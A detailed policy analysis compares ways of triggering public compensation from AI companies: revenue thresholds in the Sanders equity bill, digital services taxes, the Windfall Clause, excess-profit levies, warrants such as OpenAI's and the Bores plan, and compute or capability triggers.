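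The bill does not limit the tax to American companies or to sales in the United States. Read literally, it would apply to a Taiwanese chipmaker. This is probably unintended, because the bill also has rules for treating some companies that move abroad as American, which would be unnecessary if the tax already applied to foreign companies.

### Which receipts count

The bill's $200 million test counts only receipts from AI businesses, so a supermarket chain with $50 billion in grocery sales and $10 million in robot sales would be far below the threshold. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* describes the test correctly, but several other accounts do not. Reason reports that counting gross receipts lets Sanders include "total money earned from all sources." Broadband Breakfast describes the targets as companies that have $200 million or more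 in annual gross receipts and engage in AI activities, a description that would include the supermarket chain.

The bill's own summary also contains a small error. It puts the threshold at "$200 million or more," while the text requires receipts to exceed $200 million. The difference affects only a company with receipts of exactly $200 million, but it would determine who owns half of that company.

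Even under the correct reading, it is hard to tell how much of a mixed business's receipts would count. The test counts receipts from an AI "trade or business," and a business qualifies if it engages in activities related to AI. Suppose a company sells $1 billion worth of network switches, a tenth of them to AI data centers. The full $1 billion might count as AI receipts if all the switch sales are one business, but only $100 million would if the sales to data centers are a separate business.

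AI revenue is even harder to measure when a company uses AI inside another product. A social network may use AI to choose which posts people see, but its money comes from advertisers. An office software company may add an AI assistant to a subscription without raising the price. Neither company's invoices show how much revenue came from AI. Treasury officials would need a rule for dividing such revenue, and under different plausible rules the social network's AI revenue could be zero or many billions of dollars.

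### One year, a fixed figure and no exit

The test in section 448 uses a company's average receipts over the three previous tax years. The Sanders bill leaves out the averaging, so a single year of high receipts is enough to trigger it. Suppose a supplier has AI receipts of $50 million, then $60 million, then $210 million because of one unusually large order. Its three-year average is about $107 million, but under the bill it would permanently lose half its shares to the public.

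Averaging has a drawback too, because it delays coverage of companies that grow very fast, as the most important AI companies do. Suppose a developer has receipts of $20 million, $100 million, $400 million and $1 billion in its first four years. The Sanders bill would cover it in the third year. The averaging in section 448, with a $200 million line, would not cover it until the fifth. A rule that required receipts above the line in two consecutive years would cover the developer in its fourth year and would not be triggered by the supplier's unusual order.

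The $200 million figure also never changes. With inflation of 3% a year, $200 million in ten years would buy what about $149 million buys today, so the bill would gradually reach smaller companies. This is odd because other figures in the bill do change. The Treasury would adjust the computing threshold for AI services every year, and the rule for reporting large purchases uses a figure from section 448 that rises with inflation.

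The bill also does not say how a company would leave the system. It covers a company that meets the test for "any" tax year after 2025, which suggests that one qualifying year would cover the company permanently. The public would keep its shares even if the company's receipts later fell to $20 million. This is reasonable for shares already handed over, since the public would share in the company's decline like any other owner. The continuing duties are harder to defend. The company would apparently still owe the government new shares whenever it issued shares to anyone else, and would still have to stay out of every other line of business.

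A yearly tax on revenue has none of these problems. A company stops paying when its revenue falls below the threshold, and after an unusually good year it owes the tax for that year only.

### Separating AI from other business

The Sanders bill takes shares in whole companies, so without a separation rule the public would receive half of Amazon's grocery stores along with half of its data centers. The bill therefore orders the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, to make every covered company separate its AI business from everything else within 90 days.

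The separation has to be nearly complete. The AI company could not:

- run any other kind of business
- own shares in a non-AI business or lend it money
- belong to an owner that is engaged in any other business
- share directors or officers with a company outside the law's coverage
- take part in a joint venture with such a company

The ban on outside owners would force Microsoft to give up its stake in OpenAI. Read literally, it would also apply to an insurance company that owned a few shares, which would remove many of the ordinary investors in a listed company. The drafters may have meant only owners with control, but the text sets no minimum stake.

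Making the AI business a separate company puts a price on its sales to the former parent and makes clear what the public's half includes. But someone must first decide what counts as the AI business. Axios compares the task to distinguishing online from offline business in 1998, shortly before the two became impossible to separate. A chipmaker, for example, may sell nearly identical chips for video games and for AI, designed by the same engineers. Splitting that company would mean duplicating its design teams or forcing one half to license technology from the other.

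Ninety days is far too short for this. The US government's breakup of AT&T, the telephone monopoly, took almost two years from the agreement in January 1982 to the separation in January 1984. AT&T's local telephone companies were already distinct businesses, unlike AI inside a search engine.

The deadline also leaves two gaps. The tax falls on the "separated entity" when separation is complete or when the 90 days run out, whichever comes first. This is meant to stop companies from delaying, but if the separation is unfinished on the ninetieth day, there is no separated entity to take shares in. The bill also sets one deadline for covered companies that exist when it becomes law and another for those "established" afterwards. A company founded in 2024 that first passes $200 million in 2029 fits neither description well. The summary gives such companies 90 days from when they qualify, and the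 text could easily be changed to match.

### What it costs to cross the line

A robotics company that investors value at $4 billion, with AI receipts of $199 million, would cross the revenue trigger by selling another $2 million worth of robots. As American Action Forum explains, a company with 100 shares would then have to create 100 new ones and give them to the Treasury. The original owners would lose about $2 billion, because they would own only half of a company whose business had barely changed.

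A yearly charge of 3% on receipts above $200 million would cost the same company $30,000. It would owe $2 billion in a year if its receipts reached about $67 billion.

This comparison exaggerates the effect of the cliff, because half a company is a much bigger payment than 3% of its sales, whatever the company's size. A fairer comparison is with a marginal version of the same share transfer, in which the public's share would be 50% multiplied by the fraction of receipts above the line. If a company had receipts of $400 million, half of them would be above the line, so the public would own 25%. The table assumes that every company is worth 20 times its receipts, as the robotics company roughly is.

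| AI receipts | Value of public's shares, Sanders bill | Value of public's shares, marginal version | 3% charge, each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $199 million | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $201 million | $2 billion | $10 million | $30,000 |
| $400 million | $4 billion | $2 billion | $6 million |
| $1 billion | $10 billion | $8 billion | $24 million |
| $10 billion | $100 billion | $98 billion | $294 million |

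The marginal version would give the public almost as large a stake in the largest companies. At $10 billion in receipts, the public would own 49% instead of 50%. This version would nearly eliminate the penalty for crossing the threshold, and owners would always gain from growth. Its main drawback is that a company would have to issue more shares to the public as it grew, so the government would need to check its receipts every year. The public would also have little say in companies just over the threshold, though it has the least reason to want a say in those.

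Whether a company would stop growing at $199 million depends on its prospects. If its value stays at 20 times its receipts, its original owners need $400 million in receipts before their half is worth $4 billion again. Owners who expect receipts to level off at $300 million would do better to stay below $200 million, but those who expect $2 billion would keep growing, since half of $40 billion is far more than all of $4 billion. The threshold would do little to hold back a developer with prospects like OpenAI's. It would matter most to medium-sized suppliers and robot makers, which Sanders rarely mentions.

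Investors would also anticipate the transfer and pay less for shares in any start-up likely to pass $200 million, so its owners would bear part of the cost years before they owed anything.

### Size tests in other laws

California's SB 53, a 2025 AI safety law, has a higher revenue threshold and much milder consequences. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a "large frontier developer" is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Such a company must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Developers with less revenue have lighter reporting duties. Legislators raised the threshold from $100 million while narrowing the bill to meet opponents' concerns.

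*More on SB 53*, a commentary on the bill, points out that the $500 million includes revenue from every part of the company. The computing test already identifies the AI companies, so revenue only has to show whether a company can afford the paperwork. Revenue from other products shows this as well as revenue from AI does, so California doesn't need to decide which revenue comes from AI.

SB 53 also handles timing better than the Sanders bill. A company knows on 1 January whether it qualifies, because the test uses the previous year's revenue. The state's technology department must review the definitions annually and recommend changes to the legislature. Maldonado reports in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that New York, Illinois and the drafters of a federal bill have adopted California's definition of a frontier model.

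Digital services taxes are closer to compensation triggers, because companies that pass a revenue threshold have to pay. They tax the revenue that large online businesses earn from a country's users. Britain's law, *Digital services tax*, applies to a group with more than £500 million in digital services revenue worldwide and more than £25 million in the UK. The charge is 2% of UK revenue above £25 million, according to the government's guide *Work out your Digital Services Tax*.

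The British tax combines a cliff at £500 million of worldwide digital revenue with a marginal threshold at £25 million of UK digital revenue. A group that earns £300 million of its digital revenue in the UK pays nothing if its worldwide total is exactly £500 million. If it earns one more pound, it owes 2% of £275 million, or £5.5 million. That is only about 1% of its worldwide digital revenue, and few companies would turn away customers to avoid it.

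France charges a 3% digital services tax, with revenue thresholds of €750 million worldwide and €25 million in France. According to EconoFact's *The US*, an article on the transatlantic dispute over these taxes, this catches Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft but few French companies apart from Criteo, an advertising firm. Austria has the same two thresholds and charges 5% on online advertising, according to the Tax Foundation (2026). The Tax Foundation also finds that about half of the European members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have introduced, proposed or announced such a tax. The choice of threshold can therefore affect which country the taxpayers come from as well as how big they are, which has led the US to threaten retaliation.

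Digital services taxes raise little compared with what Sanders has in mind. Bloomberg Government's *It's Time to Abandon Digital Services Taxes for a Superior System*, an opinion article, calls the revenue disappointing and reports $956 million for the UK, $891 million for France, $536 million for Italy and $442 million for Spain. Low rates on a narrow range of services could hardly raise much more, so these figures are not evidence that a revenue test fails to identify the right companies.

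The OECD's Pillar One plan adds a profitability test. It would let countries tax part of the profits of the largest multinational companies according to where their customers are, even if the companies have no offices there. The British government's *Digital Services Tax Review* explains that the plan was meant to replace national digital services taxes. It would apply to groups with more than €20 billion in revenue and profits above 10% of revenue. The countries where a group sells would share the right to tax a quarter of its profit above that 10%. For example, a company with €40 billion in revenue and €8 billion in profit has €4 billion above the 10% level, so those countries could tax €1 billion among them.

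An AI developer with €30 billion in revenue and no profit would meet Pillar One's revenue test but fail its profit test. Pillar One would mostly move existing tax between countries instead of creating a new payment to the public. Governments have not brought it into force, and KPMG (2026) described the negotiations as stalled in July.

| Rule | Revenue line | Further condition | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
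| Sanders bill | $200 million from AI | None | Half the company's shares |
| SB 53 | $500 million from all business | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Safety disclosures |
| UK digital services tax | £500 million from digital services worldwide | More than £25 million of it in the UK | 2% a year of UK revenue above £25 million |
| French digital services tax | €750 million worldwide | At least €25 million in France | 3% a year |
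| Pillar One | €20 billion from all business | Profit above 10% of revenue | Other countries may tax part of the profit |

The Sanders bill has the lowest revenue threshold in the table and the heaviest consequence, a 50% transfer. A legislator who wanted to keep that transfer could combine it with the higher threshold from any of the other entries.

### Why count receipts instead of profit

Tax officials can check a company's reported sales against its buyers' records. The Sanders bill would require any business that buys more than a certain amount of AI products in a year ($25 million, according to the summary) to report the purchases and the seller's name to the tax authorities. If a chipmaker declared $150 million in AI sales and its customers reported $400 million in purchases, the discrepancy would be obvious. The method works less well for a company that sells $20 subscriptions to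 millions of people, none of whom would have to report anything.

Profit depends much more on accounting choices than revenue does. Suppose an AI company has revenue of $300 million in one year, spends $150 million on wages and electricity, and buys $200 million worth of chips. With the same revenue, it has a loss of $50 million if it deducts the full cost of the chips that year, or a profit of $110 million if it spreads the cost evenly over five years. Multinational companies can also lower their profit in one country by paying a subsidiary in another for the use of patents or software.

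Receipts also depend on accounting choices. Developers often sell their models through cloud companies that keep part of the price. If customers pay $240 million and the cloud company keeps a fifth, the developer could report $240 million or $192 million, depending on whether it counts the full price or only its own share. The Sanders bill's threshold falls between those figures. Still, a short regulation could settle that question for everyone, whereas disputes about profit come up again with each new kind of cost.

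Revenue is easy to measure, but a charge on it ignores costs, so it takes a larger share of profit from companies with low margins. A 3% charge on all receipts would take 60% of the profit of a server assembler that makes 5 cents of profit on each dollar of sales, but only 6% of the profit of a chip designer that makes 50 cents. The Sanders bill partly avoids this problem, because a half stake in a barely profitable company is usually worth less than the same stake in a very profitable one with equal sales.

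A company that loses money also has to pay. With $1 billion in receipts and $1.5 billion in costs, a developer would owe $24 million under the 3% charge and would have to borrow it or raise it from investors. Supporters of a receipts test can reply that many AI companies lose money because they choose to spend heavily on growth. Under a profit test, such a company could pay nothing for years while its owners became billionaires. That is a good argument for charging a company like OpenAI but a weak one for charging a struggling competitor, which may have no rich investors and, unlike Google or Microsoft, no other products whose income could cover the charge.

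As a compromise, Britain's digital services tax lets a group with a low profit margin on its UK digital services choose an alternative calculation that reduces the charge, and a group that makes a loss on them can avoid it. But the group then has to work out its UK operating margin for each service, so tax officials still have to check how it allocated its costs.

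## Triggers set by profit or by company value

A company owes nothing under a trigger set by profit until it earns more than it spends. A trigger set by company value depends on what investors expect the company to earn later, so it can apply years before the company makes a profit.

### The Windfall Clause

The most detailed profit trigger designed for AI is a contract. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed that AI companies promise to give away part of their profits if those profits become enormous. Only companies that signed would owe anything, so the Clause is not itself a compensation trigger, but a legislature could enact the same payment schedule as a tax.

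The amount owed depends on a company's yearly profit before income tax, measured as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Higher brackets have higher rates, and each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket. The dollar figures in the table are based on the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), which projects world output of about $126.3 trillion for 2026.

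| Profit as a share of world product | Profit in 2026 dollars | Owed on profit in this bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $126 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $126 billion to $1.26 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.26 trillion to $12.6 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12.6 trillion | 50% |

An AI company that made $2 trillion in profit in 2026 would owe nothing on the first $126 billion, 1% of the next $1,137 billion, and 20% of the remaining $737 billion. The total would be about $159 billion, or 8% of its profit.

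When O'Keefe's group wrote the report, Saudi Aramco was the only company with profits above the threshold of 0.1% of world product. Apple's 2018 profits were about 0.06%. Nvidia has since passed the threshold too. Its operating income for the fiscal year ending in January 2026 was $130.4 billion, while 0.1% of world product in 2025 was $118.2 billion. On that income, it would owe 1% of the difference, or about $122 million. But the IMF also publishes a larger figure for world output, adjusted for lower prices in poorer countries. That figure would have put the threshold at $210 billion, and Nvidia would owe nothing. A contract would have to specify which figure to use.

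The 1% bracket would raise little money. Its main purpose is to get companies into the habit of paying before the sums become large and to make it harder for them to argue later that they never meant the promise to be binding. Each rate applies only to earnings above its threshold, so a company always keeps more money by earning more.

Under the schedule, companies owe more when the same total profit is concentrated in fewer of them. If ten companies each earned $1.2 trillion, they would owe about $107 billion between them. A single company earning the same $12 trillion would owe about $2.2 trillion. This suits a proposal meant to address the risk of one company taking over much of the economy. It is less suited to compensating displaced workers, who need the money just as much if ten companies have replaced them.

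### Why a company might sign

O'Keefe's group argued that the promise would cost little because a windfall is unlikely. In a shorter paper with the same title, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) imagined a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onward. Allowing for growth in world product by then, the company would owe $488 billion a year. They discounted those payments by 10% a year and multiplied by the 1% chance, which gave an expected cost in 2019 of about $650 million. That is roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015.

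In return, a company might attract idealistic researchers and reduce the risk that a government would seize its assets. The report gives a precedent from the Belgian Congo, where the mining company Union Minière made so much from uranium for the atomic bomb that its profits became a political problem. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a large check for social welfare. The governor declined because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

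The low expected cost also matters legally, because American directors may give away company money if the gift is reasonable and serves the company's interests. Courts in Delaware, where many large companies are incorporated, have used the limit on tax-deductible gifts, 10% of taxable income, as a guide to what is reasonable. At today's world product, a company earning $5 trillion would exceed that limit, owing about 15% of its profit under the Clause. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that courts judge a decision by what directors knew when they made it. They compare the Clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors valued the company at about $100 million. The options were reasonable pay at the time, although he later made $5.3 billion from them before tax.

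This reasoning works only while a windfall looks remote. If the $488 billion payments began in 10 years instead of 41, the same 1% chance would cost about $17 billion today. Signing therefore costs a company more as its prospects of a windfall improve, and costs the most for the companies most likely to earn one. O'Keefe's group recognized this and called the project time-sensitive. No AI company is known to have signed.

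O'Keefe and colleagues conceded that taxation might be better overall. They preferred the Clause partly because it needs a few companies to agree rather than a political majority, and partly because the money could go to people in any country. A tax passed by Congress would more easily make an unwilling company pay, but would probably benefit mostly Americans.

### A model of rivals deciding whether to sign

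A company may also worry that signing would put it at a disadvantage in a race with its rivals. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) examined this problem with game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others do. They added the Clause to an existing model of a race to build AI powerful enough to transform society.

In the model, each firm has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows development, so a firm's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that the world avoids disaster. If disaster occurs, every firm gets nothing. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*. The number *e*, called enmity, measures how much firms hate losing. When *e* is 0.5, a rival's victory is half as bad as a disaster.

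Suppose there are two firms, *e* is 0.5, and both know that the leader's capability is 0.2 higher. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the follower could win by choosing slightly less than 0.6. Its expected payoff would be almost 0.6, compared with 0.4 for losing. To prevent this, the leader lowers its own safety to 0.4, the lead divided by *e*, where the follower has nothing to gain by overtaking it. The follower would then have to drop to 0.2 to win, and its expected payoff would be 0.2 whether it won or lost. The leader wins with a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster.

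Under the Clause, the winner gives a share of the prize to good causes. Firms would rather keep the money, but they prefer a donation to a disaster. Suppose they consider a donation 30% as bad as a disaster, and therefore worth 0.7 to both winner and loser. Winning then matters less, so the follower is less eager to cut safety and the leader can be more careful.

| Share of prize pledged | Chance of disaster | Leader's expected payoff | Follower's expected payoff |
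|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 8% | 58% | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 32% | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| About 68% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.64 |

Both firms gain from a large pledge even though it leaves them a smaller share of the prize, because without the pledge a disaster would probably destroy the prize.

Bova and colleagues also studied firms that sign before they know who is ahead. With two firms and typical settings, they found that each would rather pledge the entire prize than have no clause, provided it sees donations as no more than about 40% as bad as disaster. With five firms, their formula raises that limit to about 67%, because more competitors make the race more dangerous and each firm gains more from making it safer. Firms usually still prefer the clause after they learn one another's capabilities. The exception is a leader so far ahead that it can be perfectly safe and still win,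 because the clause takes part of its prize without making it safer.

These results depend on pledges much larger than those in O'Keefe's schedule. Under that schedule, a company earning $2 trillion today would owe 8% of its profit. In the example above, an 8% pledge lowers the chance of disaster by only two percentage points. A schedule meant to make the race safer would need far higher rates, which would make companies less willing to sign.

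The analysis also makes the generous assumptions that the race has a single winner, that a disaster hurts all firms equally, and that the winner keeps its promise even though it may have become powerful enough to defy a court. The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so a single refusal would stop it. Firms within one country couldn't refuse a tax, but a rival abroad might stay outside it.

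### Taxes on excess profit

Governments have often taxed windfalls without waiting for companies to volunteer. The US crude oil windfall profit tax of 1980 applied as the government was lifting price controls on domestic oil. Despite its name, it was an excise tax on the difference between the selling price of a barrel and a base price fixed by law:

*tax per barrel = rate × (selling price − base price)*

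The top rate of the windfall tax on oil was 70% of the difference between a barrel's sale price and its base price. At that rate, a producer who sold a barrel for $30 with a base price of $13 owed $11.90. Congress set lower rates for newly discovered oil and for small producers to preserve the incentive to drill. The tax raised about $80 billion before Congress repealed it in 1988. Forecasts had been more than $300 billion, and the shortfall was mainly due to falling oil prices. The tax was easy to calculate because oil is a standard product with a known price from before the windfall. AI has no comparable base price. Developers keep releasing better models and cutting the price of older ones, so a company may earn more while its prices fall.

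The European Union's 2022 levy on fossil fuel companies measured profit more directly. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine drove up energy prices, the EU told member countries to charge at least 33% of profits that were more than 20% above a company's average for 2018 to 2021:

*charge = 33% × (this year's profit − 1.2 × average past profit)*

Under the EU's temporary levy on fossil fuel companies' surplus profits, a company that had averaged €1 billion in annual profit and then earned €3 billion owed 33% of the €1.8 billion above 120% of its average, or €594 million. The levy applied to profits from 2022, 2023 or both, and the European Commission expected it to raise about €25 billion.

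The EU could use past profit as its baseline because oil and gas companies had long records and their windfall had a sudden cause. A young AI company has no normal years to use as a baseline. It may have lost money throughout the base period or not existed then. The EU rules counted a negative average as zero, so a company that had averaged a loss would owe 33% of its entire profit in its first profitable year.

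Another baseline is a normal return on the money invested. During the Second World War, the United States let companies choose either their average earnings in 1936–39 or a set percentage of their capital as their baseline. Another method carries past losses forward with interest, so that a company owes nothing until it has recovered them. Australia's tax on offshore petroleum works roughly this way.

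The choice makes a large difference. Suppose an AI company raises $50 billion from investors, loses $20 billion in its first year, breaks even in its second, and earns $30 billion in its third.

| Baseline | Excess profit in year three | Charge at 33% |
|---|---|---|
| Average past profit, with a negative average counted as zero | $30 billion | $9.9 billion |
| A 10% return on the $50 billion invested | $25 billion | $8.3 billion |
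| Past losses carried forward with 10% yearly interest | $5.8 billion | $1.9 billion |

Carrying losses forward is the fairest method for a company that took a large risk. It doesn't account for rivals that failed completely, so the interest rate on those losses has to be high enough to reward investors for the risk of total failure. Nobody can observe the right rate, and a difference of one percentage point would be worth billions of dollars to a large developer.

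### Growth without profit

A profit trigger might take a long time to produce any money from a company like OpenAI. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was almost three times what it had been a year earlier, but its adjusted operating loss grew to $10.9 billion, from $10.1 billion in the second quarter. The true loss was larger, because the adjusted figure leaves out $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site.

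Under any of the profit rules above, OpenAI would have owed nothing for that quarter. A 3% tax on revenue would have cost it about $300 million. If a profit rule let OpenAI carry losses forward, it would have to earn back the $21 billion it lost in those two quarters, plus interest, before it owed anything under that rule.

Meanwhile OpenAI's owners were becoming much richer on paper. Investors valued the company at $852 billion in March. By November it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Some of that increase was new investors' cash, but most reflected investors' higher expectations for the company.

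A profit trigger would capture some of the gains from the AI boom, because much of what developers spend becomes revenue for their suppliers. Nvidia's operating income, for example, rose 60% in its 2026 fiscal year. If the EU's formula had applied with only the previous year as its baseline, Nvidia would have owed about $10.8 billion. Under the Windfall Clause, it would have owed about a hundredth of that.

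There is also a reasonable case for charging OpenAI nothing yet. Its services cost more to develop and provide than customers pay, and the investors who cover the difference may never get their money back. But early investors can sell their shares long before the company makes a profit, so the people who gained most may no longer be shareholders by the time it owes anything.

A profit trigger also needs a precise definition of profit. In the same quarter, Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, but an adjusted operating margin of 15%, which implies an adjusted profit of about $2.5 billion. A 33% charge on that profit would be about $840 million, while a charge on ordinary operating profit would be zero. Companies choose what to leave out of adjusted figures, so a law should refer to a standard accounting measure or define its own.

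### OpenAI's cap on returns

OpenAI once had a value trigger. When it created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, with anything above that going to the nonprofit that controlled the subsidiary. If a $10 million investment returned $3 billion, the investor would receive $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive $2 billion.

The cap worked like a marginal threshold with a rate of 100%. It took all of an investment's returns above a fixed point, so it affected only highly successful investments. Its drawback is that investors who have reached their cap gain nothing from further growth and, as O'Keefe and colleagues pointed out, could never receive another dividend.

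New investors disliked the limit too. Half of a $40 billion investment from SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, depended on OpenAI restructuring and removing it. OpenAI did so in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all owners now hold ordinary shares with no cap. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time. It also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price rises far enough.

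The exchange gave the Foundation a larger share unless OpenAI becomes extraordinarily valuable, in which case its share is smaller. Suppose the old caps would have let all investors together keep $1 trillion. If OpenAI were worth $1.2 trillion, the Foundation would have had $200 billion under the caps, compared with $312 billion from a 26% stake. At $5 trillion, it would have had $4 trillion under the caps and $1.3 trillion from the stake.

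Zvi Mowshowitz attacked the deal in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, arguing that the nonprofit had held most of the rights to the company's future profits. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports his view that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half the shares. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, defended the deal in *Built to benefit everyone*, stressing that the Foundation now has major resources before the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most human work. That is a real advantage, since the Foundation might never have received anything under the caps. But OpenAI's founders designed the caps for a world in which AI made a few people extremely rich, and in that world the Foundation now gets a much smaller share, unless the warrant makes up the difference.

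### How a warrant pays out

Suppose a company has 100 million shares worth $100 each, and the government holds a warrant to buy 10 million new shares for $300 each in ten years. If the share price is $250 at that point, the warrant is worthless, because nobody would pay $300 for a $250 share.

If the price is $500, the government pays $3 billion for its 10 million shares. The payment raises the company's value from $50 billion to $53 billion, and the company now has 110 million shares, so each is worth about $482. The government's shares are worth about $4.8 billion, a gain of $1.8 billion. The other owners bear the cost through dilution, since their shares fall from $500 to about $482. Many warrants let the holder take fewer shares without paying cash.

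| Share price after ten years | Company value before the warrant is used | Government's gain |
|---|---|---|
| $250 | $25 billion | $0 |
| $301 | $30.1 billion | $9 million |
| $500 | $50 billion | $1.8 billion |
| $1,000 | $100 billion | $6.4 billion |

This kind of warrant has a marginal threshold, because the gain starts near zero and grows with the share price. A warrant can also have a cliff. If the government could buy the 10 million shares for one cent each once the price reached $300, it would get nothing at $299 and about $2.7 billion at $300.

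AI companies already use such contracts with each other. AMD's *Warrant to Purchase Shares of Common Stock* (2025) gives OpenAI the right to buy shares in the chipmaker. OpenAI also has warrants in SB Energy, a data center developer, worth an estimated $5.5 billion. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's SB Energy Warrants Are Valued at $5.5 Billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI can use some of them when SB Energy lists on the stock market and others only as its market value reaches set milestones. Dividing a warrant into stages means that crossing any one threshold releases only some of the shares.

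The OpenAI Foundation's warrant pays out if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times its starting level after 15 years, in October 2040. The further the price is above that threshold, the more shares the Foundation receives. A tenfold rise over 15 years requires average growth of about 16.6% a year.

The condition depends on the share price, which can rise much more slowly than the company's value if the company issues new shares. The October 2025 deal valued OpenAI at about $500 billion, so with no new shares the warrant would begin to pay when the company was worth about $5 trillion. If OpenAI doubled its number of shares to raise money, the company would have to be worth about $10 trillion. According to Transformer, when the deal closed OpenAI had not disclosed how many shares the warrant covered, so outsiders could not calculate what the Foundation would receive.

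### Government warrants in the Bores plan

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator then running for Congress, proposed warrants for the federal government in April 2026. Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026) describes a program of direct payments to Americans that would begin if AI displaced many workers. Changes to the tax code, stakes in frontier AI companies and a tax on tokens would pay for it. Bores's team called the plan "an insurance policy" and denied that it would punish innovation.

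Citizens Union's *AI Is Moving Fast* explains that the stakes would be "out-of-the-money" warrants, which let the government buy shares at a price well above today's. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion, and the warrants let the government buy new shares equal to 5% of those outstanding, at three times the current share price. If the company reached $5 trillion with no other new shares, the government would gain about $95 billion. If the company reached only $2.5 trillion, the government would gain nothing, although the owners' shares would have risen in value by $1.5 trillion.

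Warrants would discourage investors much less than the Sanders bill would. An investor who expects an AI company to double in value would lose little, and a struggling company would never have to find cash. But the public would get no votes or dividends for years, and might never get any money.

Citizens Union writes that the warrants would pay off only if the companies were "wildly successful at replacing human labor," which is when people would most need the money. But a company's shares could also triple because it invented drugs, without replacing many workers. And if ten companies sold cheap AI that replaced millions of workers, none might earn enough for its shares to triple. The warrants would then be worthless just as the dividend was due, and the plan's other sources of money would have to cover the payments. A tax on tokens would suit that situation better, because it raises more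 money when AI is heavily used, even if prices and profits are low.

### When the value is disputed or falls

A private company has no daily share price, so its valuation usually comes from its latest sale of shares, which may involve only a tiny part of the company. OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation comes from a funding round whose initial part raised $11 billion, less than 1% of that amount. New investors also often get rights that other owners lack, such as being paid first if the company fails. Multiplying the price of their shares by the total number of shares then overstates the company's value.

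A company close to a threshold could set the terms of a share sale to stay below it. If the public receives a payment once a company's value passes $1 trillion, the company could sell shares at a price that implies a value of $990 billion and give the buyers better protection against losses. A law could let an independent appraiser set the value, but appraisers would have to forecast profits from products that do not exist yet, and honest forecasts could differ by hundreds of billions of dollars.

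A stock market listing gives a company a public share price, but its total value still depends on which shares are counted. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading in November 2026, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) reports a closing price of $97. The drop in price explains only part of the gap between the two valuations, because the first implies at least 17.9 billion shares and the second about 13.4 billion. The larger count probably included shares that employees and others had a right to receive later. At the closing price, that count would value Anthropic at about $1.7 trillion, so a trigger set at $1.5 trillion would apply under the larger count but not the smaller one.

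O'Keefe and colleagues considered market value a promising alternative to profit, because managers who push it down will anger their shareholders. They also noted that a company might have to pay in a year without profits. The problem is worse if the company's value later falls. If a company owes 1% of its value above $1 trillion, measured on one day, it owes $10 billion in cash when it is worth $2 trillion. If its value drops to $600 billion a year later, it has paid for a gain that no longer exists. Using the average price over several months would make a single day matter less, but would not help if the whole market had been too optimistic for a year.

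Warrants that depend on the share price at one final date have the opposite weakness, because they miss gains that are later lost. If OpenAI's shares reached 12 times their starting price in 2035 and fell back to eight times by October 2040, the Foundation's warrant would pay nothing, although investors who sold in 2035 would have made large gains. A government negotiating its own warrants could ask for the right to use them at any time before they expire. Officials would then have to decide when to sell, and they would face criticism whether the price rose or fell afterwards. A simpler rule would be to divide the warrant into ten equal parts and use one in each year when the price was high enough.

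## Triggers set by computing power or by what AI can do

A law could require a company to pay once it had trained a large enough model, or once its model could do certain kinds of work. These triggers would depend on the AI itself, whereas a share price reflects what investors expect the AI to do. They could apply before the company made any profit, even if it kept a powerful model for its own research and had nothing to sell.

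A company whose model passes a capability test may still earn little from it, either because the company gives the model away or because several rivals also pass and push prices down. A duty to pay cash could ruin such a company. Shares or warrants would suit a capability trigger better, because they cost the owners little if the model never earns anything.

A fixed milestone would also mostly affect when the leading companies had to pay, rather than which of them did, because their models are close in ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 38 tests into a single scale of ability. The ten best models were within about 0.2 points of one another, and the best score was rising by 0.55 points a year, so the tenth model was only four or five months behind the first.

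### Computing power as a stand-in

Legislators have mostly used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a stand-in for what the model can do. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. Developers can estimate training compute before training begins, and officials can check it against chip purchases and cloud bills.

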